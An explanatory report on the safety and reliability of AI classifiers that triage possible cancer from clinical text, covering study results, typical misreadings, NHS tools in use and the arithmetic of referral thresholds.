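# Safety and reliability of AI classifiers that triage cancer from clinical text

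## What do text-based cancer classifiers do, and where does triage use them?

A text-based cancer classifier is software that reads clinical text and returns a cancer category, a finding or a probability of cancer. The text can be a general practitioner's (GP's) consultation note, a referral letter, a radiology or pathology report, or a message a patient types into an app. Much of the interest in this software comes from triage, which means deciding how urgently a patient or document gets attention, and from whom. At present, people do most of this work by reading. A 2026 review of the field, *Systematic literature review and narrative synthesis*, describes specialist teams reviewing referral letters by hand, which is slow and produces judgements that vary between readers.

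Figures from England show why health services want help with triage. About a fifth of people with cancer are diagnosed after an emergency presentation, and around a third of those report several GP consultations beforehand, according to *Clinical decision support technologies for identifying possible cancer during primary care consultations* (2026), a scoping document from NICE, which advises the National Health Service (NHS) on treatments and technology. Yet only 7% of patients referred to urgent clinics turn out to have cancer, according to Leeds Teaching Hospitals NHS Trust's *Pioneering AI test developed in Leeds could speed up urgent cancer referrals*.

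### Three different tasks

Labelling means sorting a diagnosis that a doctor has already made and written down. *Cancer Diagnosis Categorization in Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* (Hashtarkhani, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) used the records of 3,456 cancer patients in Tennessee. Of these patients, 720 had no standard diagnosis code, only what a clinician had typed on the treatment plan form. These entries ranged from full descriptions to ones as short as "left RMT", for the retromolar trigone, the patch of gum behind the last lower molar. The software had to place each entry in one of 14 categories, such as breast, lung or metastasis. The researchers wanted the labels for a later model of interrupted radiotherapy, so a wrong label would have made the dataset less accurate but would not have delayed anyone's diagnosis.

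Extraction means pulling specified facts out of a longer document. Abioye, Ashraf and colleagues used language models in *RAPTOR* to extract symptoms and test results from referral forms for suspected bowel cancer. The results included the faecal immunochemical test (FIT), which detects hidden blood in stool. In *Can decision models extract clinical data from cancer pathology reports?*, Mallick and Roy (2026) extracted 25 fields from each of 1,113 reports on mouth cancer, including tumour size, spread to lymph nodes and whether the edge of the removed tissue was free of tumour.

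Risk estimation is harder because the text doesn't yet contain the answer. The software has to use symptoms, results and history to estimate the chance that a person has an undiagnosed cancer, as a Dutch model trained on GPs' notes does. An expert can check a label or an extracted finding by rereading the text, but to check a risk estimate, researchers have to find out who later turned out to have cancer. A model that finds nerve invasion in pathology reports almost without error may therefore be useless at identifying GP patients with early pancreatic cancer.

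It can be hard to tell which of these tasks a product performs. NICE describes LEO, a tool from the company Mizaic, as using language models to extract details from GP notes and fixed rules to compare those details with referral guidelines. Either stage can fail. The resulting alert looks to the GP like a judgement about risk, although it comes from a checklist.

### One patient's path through the documents

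Suppose a 63-year-old woman has lost weight and her bowel habit has changed. If her practice takes requests online, the description she types is the first text available for triage. A triage tool could use it to send her to a GP, a pharmacist or self-care advice, either directly or through staff.

When a GP writes a note at an appointment, a classifier in the record system could display a prompt raising the possibility of cancer. The GP then decides whether to refer the patient, order tests or ask them to come back if the symptoms persist. Under NICE's referral guideline, urgent referral is appropriate when about 3% of people with the same features would have cancer. Some tools prompt earlier, at 2%, so that the GP can check for anything that raises the risk. If no prompt appears and the GP has not thought of cancer, no one else is checking for it.

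The NHS standard is to confirm or rule out cancer within 28 days of referral, and the target is to meet it for 80% of patients. Hospital staff read the referral letter and decide whether to send the patient straight for a test or see them in clinic first. A classifier could extract the facts they need for that decision. Abioye and colleagues found that their two models matched clinicians' extraction on 94.8% and 93.7% of fields and worked about ten times faster. However, they tested the models on synthetic referrals, 111 in total, and these averages count the GP's fax number as much as the patient's weight loss, which the better model extracted correctly in only 78% of forms.

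Suppose she then has a CT scan, and a radiologist interprets the images and dictates a report. A text classifier could move reports of a likely tumour up the bowel team's list, or extract the cancer's stage for the specialists who plan her treatment. (Image-reading AI works a step earlier, on the scan itself.) After surgery, a pathologist writes another report. The diagnosis is settled by then, but her cancer team still has to decide whether she needs further treatment, and how soon. Mallick and Roy suggest that classifiers could flag reports with features that warrant it, and the team would act on the flag.

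Finally, a cancer registry codes her case for statistics and research. Trained staff normally do this work, which is again labelling and extraction, although registries in the United States already let software code some pathology reports unaided. An error at this stage distorts the statistics but comes too late to affect when she is seen.

### How the models produce an answer

BioBERT, one of the models that Hashtarkhani and colleagues tested, is an encoder, which means it converts text into numbers but doesn't generate text. It splits a passage into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a list of numbers, and adjusts each list based on the surrounding tokens, so "mass" gets different numbers in "rectal mass" than in "body mass index". A final layer converts the result into one score per category, and the category with the highest score is the prediction.

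BioBERT's developers first trained it on general biomedical text. Fine-tuning then adapts it to one task by running labelled examples through the network and adjusting its weights to reduce errors. Hashtarkhani and colleagues made three passes through their training data and capped the input at 128 tokens. That is enough for a one-line diagnosis but not for a pathology report. The longest report in Mallick and Roy's set was about 1,300 tokens. The model's 14 categories are also fixed during training, so adding another would require retraining.

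A generative language model, such as the ones behind chatbots, produces text one token at a time, choosing each as a likely continuation of the text so far. The user makes it classify by writing a prompt. The prompt in the Tennessee study gave the diagnosis, the category list and the instruction "Respond only with the exact category name from the list". The user can change the categories in a minute by editing the prompt. But the model can still write something that is not on the list, so the researchers added a script that matched answers to categories with similar spelling and marked the rest "No match". On free text, GPT-4o, a general-purpose model that OpenAI has since replaced, was right for 81.9% of entries and BioBERT for 81.6%. Developers can now also restrict a generative model's output to a list of allowed values, as Mallick and Roy did.

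TypeSafe AI introduced decision models, the newest kind of classifier, in September 2026. A decision model takes a text and a set of questions, each with its own list of options. For each question, it returns one option and a probability for every option. For nerve invasion, the options might be "present", "absent", "indeterminate" and "not reported". The output resembles an encoder's, but the user can rewrite the questions without retraining the model.

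In Mallick and Roy's test, a small decision model, Tev1 4B, got 91.7% of fields right and took 15 seconds per report. A generative model more than twice its size, running on the same machine, got 91.8% right and took 61 seconds. GLM-5.3-flash, a generative model running in the cloud, got 98.6% right. The difference comes partly from how the two kinds of model handle measurements. A generative model can copy out "1.2 cm" and leave ordinary code to assign the size band, whereas a decision model has to find the figure, convert it and compare it with the bands in a single step. The probabilities from decision models also need careful interpretation, because the developers of Nimble 9B, the other decision model in the test, describe its figures as scores scaled to add up to one, not as calibrated estimates of how likely it is to be right.

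### Measuring a classifier on 1,000 patients

Suppose 1,000 people arrive by urgent referral and 7% have cancer, as in the Leeds figure. A hypothetical classifier flags 90% of the people with cancer and 20% of those without.

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 63 | 186 | 249 |
| Not flagged | 7 | 744 | 751 |
| Total | 70 | 930 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of the group who have cancer, here 70 in 1,000. Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of people with cancer whom the classifier flags, here 63 of 70, or 90%. Specificity is the share of people without cancer whom it leaves unflagged, here 744 of 930, or 80%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who have cancer, here 63 of 249, or about 25%, so about three in four flags are false alarms.

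Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is 807 in 1,000, or 81%. A program that never flagged anybody would score 93% and miss all 70 cancers. Accuracy can mislead in real evaluations too. In Mallick and Roy's reports, the pathologist had found tumour at the cut edge in 33 of 1,113 cases, and Tev1 detected 16 of those 33. Because it raised very few false alarms, its accuracy on that finding works out at about 98%, compared with 97% for answering "not involved" every time.

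PPV also depends heavily on where the classifier is used. If the same classifier ran in a GP surgery and 1% of the patients it checked had cancer, it would flag 9 patients with cancer and 198 without for every 1,000 checked, and PPV would drop to about 4%. This assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same, which they may not, because GPs see disease at an earlier stage and with vaguer symptoms than hospital clinics do.

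All these figures depend on the threshold, the probability above which the output triggers an action. With a lower threshold, the classifier would catch some of the 7 missed cancers but raise more false alarms. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't depend on a single threshold. It is the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen person with cancer above a randomly chosen person without it. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because the AUROC measures only ranking, a model can have an excellent AUROC even when every probability it gives is several times too high.

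### What is in use or announced in late 2026

The national AI cancer rollout that ministers announced in June 2026 works on images. The Department of Health and Social Care's *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients* (2026) says that half of England's NHS trusts have tools that analyse chest X-rays for radiologists, and that all are due to have them by 2029. Clinical Services Journal's *AI-driven technology does not speed up lung cancer diagnosis* reported on a randomised trial of such tools across five trusts. When AI moved abnormal X-rays forward, the median wait for a radiologist's report fell from 47 hours to 34, but the later steps had not changed and patients did not get a cancer diagnosis significantly sooner. Reordering a queue of documents may likewise fail to speed up diagnosis.

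In general practice, NICE is assessing six tools that prompt GPs about possible cancer during a consultation. It describes only two, LEO and C the Signs, as analysing free text. Others, such as the electronic Risk Assessment Tools from Macmillan Cancer Support, depend on coded entries, so they miss a note that a patient's trousers have become loose unless the GP also adds the code for weight loss. LEO's makers plan to connect it to the two main GP record systems by the end of 2026. C the Signs is also being piloted in Suffolk and north-east Essex, where, according to Healthcare Management's *Suffolk and North East Essex ICB launches AI cancer detection pilot*, staff use it to search records for people at raised risk and text them an invitation to a symptom assessment. NICE took its descriptions largely from manufacturers and experts and has not verified them. NICE (2026) issued the final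 scope on 23 July and lists the assessment as in progress.

Another group of tools takes patients' own words as input and is built for all complaints, not specifically for cancer. *Improving the accuracy of artificial intelligence triage in primary care* describes a plan to rebuild the triage models of Patchs, an online consultation service that GP practices already use, with a large language model as one of four designs. The software company OneAdvanced has piloted a model trained on patients' online requests. TelcoNews UK's *OneAdvanced & NVIDIA test sovereign AI for NHS triage* (2026) reports that the model sorted requests into categories more accurately than a control group of GPs, but this does not show that patients end up in the right place.

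The biggest plan is for the NHS App. In July 2026, NHS England's *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times and improve care* set out plans to extend an AI triage tool to more than 200,000 patients within 12 months and to all users of the app by April 2028. The tool asks patients questions and adapts them to the answers. It works mainly from text, though it can also ask for photos. Accounts differ on whether a clinician always reviews the answers before the patient is directed to care. HTN's *NHS App AI triage tool pilot highlights benefits* (2026) describes a clinician reviewing a summary before the practice contacts the patient. NHS England describes the tool as either directing the patient to a service, which can mean a pharmacy or self-care advice, or passing information to clinicians. If NHS England's description is right, some people with early symptoms of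 cancer could be sent elsewhere before any clinician has seen what they typed.

The pilot, at a Sussex practice with 23,000 patients, cut the number of people queuing on the phone by 29%. Pulse's *NHS England to speed up rollout of app AI triage tool* noted that NHS England had not published how many patients used the tool or whether it reduced the practice's total workload. NHS England announced results only for the phone queue and patient satisfaction, which don't measure whether people with warning signs of cancer reached a doctor any sooner.

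## Which cancers and which kinds of text do they get wrong?

Little is publicly known about the errors made by tools the NHS already uses, so most of the evidence comes from research on stored records and invented forms. In that research, classifiers do well when a document states the answer in standard wording. They do worse on shorthand, symptoms, findings that a doctor has hedged, and cancer that has spread. Few researchers publish results for each cancer separately, so it is harder to tell how classifiers compare on, say, breast and bowel cancer.

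### One-line diagnoses

Hashtarkhani and colleagues tested the same models on two kinds of wording. Their 3,456 patient records contained 762 different diagnosis descriptions. Of these, 326 were the official wording attached to a diagnosis code, such as "Malignant neoplasm of glottis", and 436 were free text. Two oncologists provided the reference answers by placing each description in one of the 14 categories.

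| Model | Coded descriptions right | Free text right |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 90.8% | 81.9% |
| BioBERT | 90.8% | 81.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 88.9% | 75.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 81.0% | 64.2% |
| Llama 3.2 | 77.6% | 64.2% |

Newer models have replaced all five, so the percentages are out of date and the kinds of error are more informative. GPT-4o got about 30 of the coded descriptions wrong, and in 10 of those it classified a benign tumour as a cancer of the brain or nervous system. The official wording often leaves out the word "benign", so the correct answer depended on knowing which tumours are benign.

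GPT-4o misclassified about 79 free-text descriptions. Its most common mistake, made 14 times, was labelling metastasis (cancer that has spread from where it began) as lung or chest cancer. Gemini made the same mistake 25 times, while GPT-3.5 and Llama more often labelled metastasis as a brain tumour.

The study's rules probably caused some of these errors. The oncologists put all metastatic disease in one category, wherever the cancer had started. Under that rule, "66-year-old male with metastatic esophageal adenocarcinoma" belongs under metastasis, although "gastrointestinal" would be a reasonable answer. The prompt covered benign tumours and entries that fitted no category, but it gave no rule for metastasis. BioBERT could learn the rule from its labelled examples, and metastasis was not the source of either of its two most common free-text errors. A hospital that uses a generative model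 would need to write such rules into the prompt.

The models also often assigned a specific cancer to vague entries that the oncologists had marked "Unknown", some of which were a single word, such as "pelvis" or "right". GPT-4o put nine of the dataset's 35 unknown descriptions under breast cancer. In a triage list, such a label would look as definite as any other and hide how little the clinician had written.

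These figures measure accuracy per description, not per patient. Three descriptions covered all 304 patients with prostate cancer, so misclassifying one of them could mislabel about a hundred people. The 35 unknown descriptions covered only 46 patients.

The paper also reports inconsistent figures for a second measure, the F1 score. F1 combines sensitivity with PPV (which computer scientists call precision) and is high only when both are high. Hashtarkhani and colleagues averaged it across categories, so poor results in small categories can pull it well below the accuracy. Their results table gives free-text F1 scores of 71.8 for GPT-4o and 61.5 for BioBERT, but their discussion gives 82.2 and 84.2. The table is more likely to be right, because the abstract and the confidence intervals match it. BioBERT's score on coded descriptions is also 84.2, which suggests a copying error. Anyone who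 relied on the discussion would conclude that BioBERT did as well on free text as on coded descriptions, when it scored 23 points lower on free text.

### Referral forms for suspected bowel cancer

Referral forms are closer to triage than treatment records are. In the RAPTOR study, Abioye and colleagues reported 94.8% accuracy for GPT-4o-mini, the better of their two models. That figure is a plain average over 42 fields, and grouping the fields shows which kinds raise it.

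| Group of fields | Number of fields | Average accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| GP and practice details | 7 | 99.7% |
| Patient details | 14 | 97.0% |
| Test results | 8 | 94.4% |
| Medical history | 6 | 93.4% |
| Symptoms and signs | 7 | 87.3% |
| All fields | 42 | 94.8% |

Half of the fields are details of the patient or the practice, most of them administrative. The model copied the practice's telephone number, fax number, email and address correctly on every form. The average for symptoms and signs is much lower:

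(99.10 + 97.30 + 96.40 + 91.89 + 88.29 + 78.38 + 59.46) ÷ 7 = 87.26

The model scored highest on abdominal mass, anal ulceration and rectal mass, and lowest on weight loss (78.38%) and iron deficiency anaemia (59.46%). Anaemia matters because a bowel tumour can bleed slowly for months without the patient noticing. On FIT, the stool test for hidden blood, the model scored 88.29%, getting 13 of 111 forms wrong.

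Some of these scores are barely better than those of a program that ignored the form. Iron deficiency anaemia was present on 50 of the 111 forms. If the field needed only a yes or no, a program that always answered "no" would have been right on 61 forms, and GPT-4o-mini was right on 66. Weight loss was present on 28 forms, so always answering "no" would have been right on 83. GPT-4o-mini was right on 87, and DeepSeek-R1, the other model in the study, on 82. A score can also be high just because a field is usually blank. Alcohol intake was missing from 101 forms, so a program that always left it empty would have scored 91%.

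GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1 had overall averages about one point apart, but they made different mistakes. On rectal bleeding, one of the main warning signs of bowel cancer, GPT-4o-mini was right on 92% of forms and DeepSeek-R1 on 61%. A hospital that chose between them on the overall average would have missed this difference. Abioye and colleagues don't separate symptoms the models missed from symptoms they invented, though the two errors would affect a patient very differently.

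The conference published the paper's peer reviews. One reviewer initially recommended a weak reject because the paper gave too little information about the invented forms and overstated its likely impact. The other two were more positive but also wanted tests on real referrals, and one pointed out that real clinical documents are messier. Abioye and colleagues replied that two bowel surgeons and a gastroenterologist had each written about 37 forms and had checked one another's work. The checking missed at least one error, because the published forms include a patient aged 125. Abioye and colleagues also said they were preparing a study of 10,000 real referrals with the patients' identities removed. The first reviewer then changed the recommendation to accept.

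The results of the larger study do not appear to have come out by December 2026. The group published a follow-up, RAPTOR+, in May, but its 223 forms were again synthetic, with 47 held back for testing. RAPTOR+ uses models that read the image of the form directly, without a separate program to turn it into text. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, read 95.2% of fields correctly. A much smaller open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, reached 96.1% after fine-tuning on the other 176 forms. These are again averages over the whole form, so readers can't tell from them whether the problem with anaemia has gone away.

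Abioye and colleagues also asked each model to draw a box around the part of the form that supported its answer, so that a clinician could check it quickly. Claude drew boxes for 82% of fields but gave both the right value and a usable box for only 1% of them. The fine-tuned model scored 75% on the same measure. Most of Claude's values were right, but a clinician who followed its boxes would have looked at the wrong part of the form almost every time.

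### Where accuracy stands in 2026

A score such as 95% means little unless we know how often people make mistakes on the same task, and few studies measure that. *Data Extraction From Oncology Imaging Reports by Large Language Models* (Passweg, Schwenke and colleagues, 2026) does. It tested five models, all running on a Basel hospital's own computers, on 300 German reports of scans from cancer patients. Two people, either doctors or medical students, read each report separately. A senior oncologist settled any disagreements, and the resulting answers became the reference.

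One task was to say, organ by organ, whether the cancer had spread. The human readers were right 98.4% of the time and the best model, gpt-oss:120b, 97.6%. All five models met the study's standard for being "noninferior" to people, which allowed them to score up to 5 percentage points lower. But the correct answer was "no metastasis" 2,441 times out of 2,634, so a program that always gave that answer would have scored 92.7%, less than 6 points below the human readers.

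The study's F1 and PPV figures imply that gpt-oss:120b missed about 49 of the 193 metastases, or a quarter, while the human readers missed about 9%. More than a third of the metastases reported by another model, llama3.3:70b, were not in the reference. Passweg and colleagues chose the 5-point margin to decide whether the models were worth developing further, and they warn that it is not a safety limit. A hospital that wanted to use one of these models to find patients with new metastases would need to look at how many cases it misses rather than at its accuracy.

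The models did worse at judging whether treatment was working. Human readers were right on 86.0% of reports and gpt-oss:120b on 78.3%. When the models labelled a cancer as having grown or spread, they were right 70% to 78% of the time, compared with 97% for people. But the task was hard for people too, and the two readers of a report agreed only 76% of the time. Radiologists often described what they saw without stating a conclusion, so some reports may not have contained the answer.

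The reference answers can be wrong too. Two senior oncologists reread the 128 answers on which gpt-oss:120b and the reference disagreed, without knowing which source each came from. They upheld the reference in 98 cases and changed it in 30. With those corrections, the model also passed the noninferiority test on treatment response. But this method favours the model, because rereading only the disagreements would miss any errors that the model and the reference shared.

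Balaji, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Metastasis Extraction From Non–Small Cell Lung Cancer Clinical Notes*, used a less reliable reference, a cancer registry at Emory University in Atlanta. More than half of the patients they first identified had missing or unknown information on metastasis. They excluded these patients and tested three models on the notes of 116 others. The best model, Google's MedGemma-27B, found 85% of the patients the registry listed as having metastases. Of the patients it flagged, 75% had metastases according to the registry, for an F1 of 0.80.

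The researchers then read the notes behind MedGemma's 23 errors. In nine cases, the notes clearly recorded a metastasis missing from the registry, so the model was right. In six, the relevant text was probably missing from the notes, and in another six the wording was ambiguous. The other two were plain misreadings. GatorTron, a much smaller encoder, made 30 errors, including 13 plain misreadings that both of the other models avoided. MedGemma therefore classified the notes more accurately than its F1 suggests, although Balaji and colleagues also checked only the cases where the model and the registry disagreed.

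When a type of metastasis is rare, most of a classifier's flags for it can be wrong. MedGemma had an F1 of about 0.8 for metastases in the liver and the bones. But only two of the 116 patients had cancer in distant lymph nodes, and the model flagged about 11, so more than four in five of its flags for that site were wrong.

Models are also less accurate on fine detail. In *Automated Tumor International Classification of Diseases Coding of Real-World Pathology Reports* (2026), researchers at a German hospital ran five models on 21,364 pathology reports. The models had to give each tumour a site code and a tissue-type code from ICD-O, the international coding system for cancers. For the site, the best F1 was 84.6% on the first three characters, which identify the organ, and 71.6% on the full code, which identifies the part of the organ. For the tissue type, the best F1 on the full code was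 only 34.7%. Results were particularly poor for rare conditions, which is one of the few clear findings about which cancers these models get wrong.

*Large language models for cancer registry abstraction* (Fuchs, Satusky and colleagues, 2026) compared the output of five models with the registry entries of 5,939 people in North Carolina who had one of seven cancers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best overall, with an F1 of about 0.8 for the tumour's grade, its stage and the side of the body it was on. The best models gave the exact date of diagnosis or first treatment only about 55% of the time, but came within 30 days about 85% of the time. Fuchs and colleagues suggest that the dates were often in a document's metadata and not in its text.

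The task was also easier than triage because the researchers gave the models only documents from 60 days before diagnosis to a year after it. At triage, there is no diagnosis yet, and nobody knows which documents matter.

*Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Nazmifar and colleagues, 2026) is the widest comparison, and it covers general clinical notes. It tested whether 46 models could identify which of 29 conditions, only three of them cancers, were present in 380 notes from two American hospitals. The highest F1 was 72.5%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored almost the same but missed a third of the conditions the human labellers had recorded. Only one person labelled each note, so the study couldn't measure how often two people would have disagreed.

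Among the open models tested, newer releases raised fewer false alarms but missed more conditions. Qwen 2 72B found 68.5% of the recorded conditions, while its successor of the same size, Qwen 2.5 72B, found 58.4%. A service that upgrades to a model with a better average score could therefore miss more patients with cancer.

Most of these studies used models that were already old when the results came out. None of the 46 models in the comparison is newer than early 2025, and the Basel, Emory and German teams used models that could run on their own computers, to keep patient records private. Newer models can do better on clear documents, as one did in Mallick and Roy's test on mouth cancer reports. But better models can't recover information missing from the notes or settle what an ambiguous sentence meant.

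### How a sentence gets misread

Most errors in these studies fall into a few types. The haemoglobin value in the table below comes from one of the RAPTOR forms, and the other examples are invented.

| Type of error | Example | Possible wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | "No evidence of liver metastases." | Liver metastases |
| Silence read as absence | "Loose stools for six weeks. Abdomen soft." | No weight loss |
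| Old disease read as current | "Breast cancer 2009, discharged from follow-up." | Has breast cancer |
| Metastasis read as a primary cancer | "Known lung cancer, now has a deposit in the left frontal lobe." | Brain tumour |
| Abbreviation | "Ca 2.4, repeat in 3/12." | Cancer |
| Units | "Hb 119.0 g/dL" | Haemoglobin ten times too high |
| Scanned form | "Weight loss: Y / N", with the Y circled by hand | No weight loss |
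| Hedged finding | "Lung nodule, metastasis not excluded." | A definite yes or a definite no |

Negation is common in cancer records because doctors spend much of their time ruling things out. *Deep Learning Models to Screen Electronic Health Records* sorted 23,977 records of bowel cancer patients. In 2,980 of them the cancer had progressed, and in 3,035 the text mentioned progression that was not present. About half the records found by a search for mentions of progression would therefore have been false positives. Modern models handle "no evidence of" much better than a word search does, but the correction can come later in the sentence, as in Balaji and colleagues' example, "Suspected metastasis confirmed to be benign meningioma".

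Preparing the text can make this worse. Balaji and colleagues shortened any note that contained certain cancer-related words by keeping only the sentences with those words. If the next sentence reported that the scan was clear but used none of them, the model never received it.

A classifier can treat an unmentioned finding or symptom as absent in some documents but not others, depending on who wrote them. A radiologist who sees a metastasis in the liver will almost always report it, so it is reasonable to treat a report on the liver that mentions none as negative. But a GP who doesn't mention weight loss may not have asked about it. The prompts in the Emory study allowed only "yes" or "no", so the model could not answer "not stated". Llama 3.1 missed four brain metastases in that study, all in patients whose available notes did not mention them. A triage classifier needs "not stated" as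 a separate answer, because that answer should prompt someone to ask the patient.

Past cancer is hard to separate from current cancer because clinicians copy text from one note to the next, so a cancer that a patient had years ago can appear in every later document. Mukherjee and colleagues did not tell their models to separate past conditions from active ones, and they acknowledge that the models may not have done so reliably. A tool that looks for new cancers could therefore flag people who finished treatment long ago, or miss a recurrence if it treats every mention of the cancer as history.

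Abbreviations are difficult because the same letters can have several meanings. "Ca" stands for either carcinoma or calcium, and "3/12" is British shorthand for three months, so the example in the table is a request to repeat a blood test. One of the Tennessee entries was "b/1 GBM". GBM is glioblastoma, a brain cancer, but a reader would need to know the clinic's habits to be sure what "b/1" means.

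The person who fills in the form can get the units wrong. A haemoglobin of 119 grams per decilitre is impossible, and the writer almost certainly meant grams per litre, which would count as mild anaemia in a man. A program that copies the entry repeats the error, but correcting it without telling anyone involves an undisclosed clinical judgement. In the RAPTOR study, GPT-4o-mini extracted haemoglobin correctly from 82% of forms and DeepSeek-R1 from 68%.

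Scanned forms add a step at which information can be lost. The original RAPTOR system first used a separate program to turn each page into text. Even after fine-tuning, that program found only 87.8% of the items it should have in a test on 15 fields. Abioye and colleagues describe it turning a handwritten "Y" into an "N", and ticks, crosses and crossed-out words caused similar trouble. The language model receives only the resulting text, so it cannot detect these errors.

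Hedged findings are different because people also disagree about them. Ambiguous wording accounted for 10 of GatorTron's 30 errors on overall metastasis. In Basel, both people and models made most of their mistakes on the lungs and lymph nodes, where radiologists tend to use less definite language. The right label also depends on the purpose. For some of their tests, Balaji and colleagues counted a lesion described as suspicious as negative unless the note confirmed it, which makes sense when the aim is to record established disease. Triage software, however, should flag suspicious lesions. A model that scored well under that rule could therefore be trained or prompted to ignore the patients who most need a test.

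### Wrong diagnoses in real records

At least one error of this kind has reached an NHS patient through software that processes clinical documents. Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, reported that a healthy London man in his twenties received an invitation to diabetic eye screening, although he didn't have diabetes. Around the time he went to hospital with severe tonsillitis, a summary by Annie, an AI tool from Anima Health, appeared in his GP record. The summary didn't mention tonsillitis but listed chest pain, probable angina and type 2 diabetes, along with medicines and their doses. It gave the hospital's address as "456 Care Road" in "Health City".

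An NHS representative said a staff member noticed the mistake and began to correct it, but was distracted and saved the original version. The error does not fit any of the types in the table, because the software seems to have invented most of the summary. A classifier limited to a fixed list could not have made up an address, but it could still have chosen the wrong diagnosis.

Other reports concern AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and write the note. A cancer classifier that later reads the note would repeat any mistakes in it, even if it read the text perfectly. Healthwatch, which represents patients in England, began researching scribes after people reported errors in their records, according to its report *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026). One scribe turned "null demyelination", meaning no damage to the coating of the nerves, into demyelination,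 according to The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*. Another replaced a prescribed drug with one that had a similar name.

None of these cases involved cancer, and they were discovered partly because patients could see that something was wrong. The London man learned of his false diagnosis because it triggered an invitation. If software had instead omitted weight loss from his referral, he would have received no letter to make him suspicious.

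## What does each error cost, and where should the referral threshold be set?

When a classifier misses a cancer, the patient is diagnosed later. A false alarm puts someone without cancer through a test and some worry, and takes up a place in the queue. Any referral threshold trades one error against the other, even if the people who chose it never worked out how many false alarms they would accept to avoid one missed cancer.

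### Missed and down-ranked cancers

How much time a patient loses depends on the mistake. If software ranks a referral letter too low, a clinician may read it a week late. If it fails to prompt a GP, the patient may have to come back with worse symptoms before anyone thinks of cancer. *The National Health Service urgent cancer referral pathway for suspected urological cancers*, an economic evaluation of a risk test called PinPoint, assumed that a missed case meant a six-month delay and noted a lack of data on the effect of short delays.

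Most research measures a different delay, from diagnosis to treatment. *Mortality due to cancer treatment delay* (Hanna, King and colleagues, 2020) pooled 34 studies of 1.27 million patients with seven kinds of cancer. Patients who waited four weeks longer for surgery had a 6% to 8% higher risk of death, or about 1.5% to 1.9% a week if the risk builds up steadily. *Time to initial cancer treatment in the United States* (Khorana, Tullio and colleagues, 2019) calculated weekly figures from the records of 3.7 million people with cancer at a treatable stage.

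| Cancer | Change in risk of death per week of delay, stage I | Stage II |
|---|---:|---:|
| Lung (non-small-cell) | +3.2% | +1.6% |
| Pancreas | +3.0% | +2.4% |
| Breast | +1.8% | +1.2% |
| Kidney | +1.3% | +1.2% |
| Bowel | +0.5% | −1.9% |
| Prostate | −5.9% | −3.1% |

Khorana and colleagues suspect that the negative numbers arise because doctors watch low-risk prostate cancers for months or years and treat aggressive ones quickly, so the numbers aren't evidence that waiting protects people. Similarly, bowel cancer patients who arrive as emergencies get treatment quickly but often do badly. This pattern, known as the waiting time paradox, can hide the harm of delay in other cancers too.

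Bias can also exaggerate the harm of delay, since frail patients may wait longer and die sooner for reasons unrelated to the wait. *Treatment delay significantly increases mortality in colorectal cancer*, which pooled 20 studies, found a 14% higher risk of death from any cause after a four-week delay. The increase was only 7% for deaths from the cancer itself, and it could have been due to chance. The pattern was reversed for breast cancer in *Quantifying the impact of treatment delays on breast cancer survival outcomes*, where a 12-week delay was associated with a 39% higher risk of death from any cause and a 71% higher risk of death from breast cancer.

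Abdulaal, Arhi and Ziprin (2020), in *Effect of Health Care Provider Delays on Short-Term Outcomes*, followed 648 English patients with bowel cancer and, unlike some other studies, found that neither diagnostic nor treatment delay affected survival. But the sample was too small to detect an effect of one or two per cent a week. Delay probably does shorten lives, by an amount that differs between cancers. Nobody can measure that amount in a randomised trial, because it would be unethical to make patients wait.

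All these percentages are relative, although Khorana and colleagues describe theirs as absolute in their abstract. Of their patients with stage I lung cancer who began treatment within six weeks, 56% were alive after five years. A death rate 3.2% higher would lower that to about 55%, or roughly one more death per 100 patients for each week of delay. The effect is smaller for breast cancer, which kills fewer of the people who have it. Hanna and colleagues assume that 12% of women die without a delay. On that basis, a four-week delay to surgery adds about one death per 100 women, and a 12-week delay adds about three.

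A cancer that software misses can spread before it is diagnosed. Studies that measure time from diagnosis and adjust for stage leave out this harm. Schut, Luik and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence for early detection of lung cancer in GPs’ clinical notes*, cite five-year survival in England of 56.6% for lung cancer found at stage 1 and 2.9% at stage 4. For bowel cancer, *Prioritisation by FIT to mitigate the impact of delays* modelled delays in the diagnostic pathway and estimated that a two-month delay reduces 10-year survival by more than 9% in stage 3 disease, and a six-month delay by more than 29%.

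### False alarms

The burden of a false alarm is harder to add up because it falls on several people. The patient has a test and some anxious days or weeks. A chest X-ray does almost no harm, whereas an endoscopy is unpleasant and carries more risk. The health service pays for the test. NICE's *Suspected Cancer* (2026), a set of replies to comments on a draft guideline, gives one estimate. The guideline committee expects new age-based thresholds for CA125, a blood test for ovarian cancer, to require another £2.4 million, partly to deal with false-positive referrals.

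A needless referral may also make other patients wait longer. England's target is for 85% of cancer patients to start treatment within 62 days, and the NHS has missed it since 2015. The current figure is 63%, according to Carnall Farrar's *National Cancer Plan for England 2026-2035* (2026), a consultancy's summary of the government's plan. Some of the patients who wait longer will have cancer, so a false alarm can cause the same kind of harm as a missed cancer, spread over more people.

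### From costs to a threshold

Suppose a patient has probability p of having cancer. Call the cost of missing a cancer C_FN (for false negative) and the cost of a needless referral C_FP (for false positive). Both are measured against the right decision for that patient. Referring the patient has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, because the referral is needless only if there is no cancer. Not referring has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Referral is therefore the better choice when

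p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

which rearranges to

p > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of C_FN to C_FP, so the ratio can also be calculated from the threshold. A service that refers at 3% is acting as if one missed cancer were as bad as about 32 needless referrals (0.97 ÷ 0.03). The ratio is 19 at a 5% threshold and 49 at 2%.

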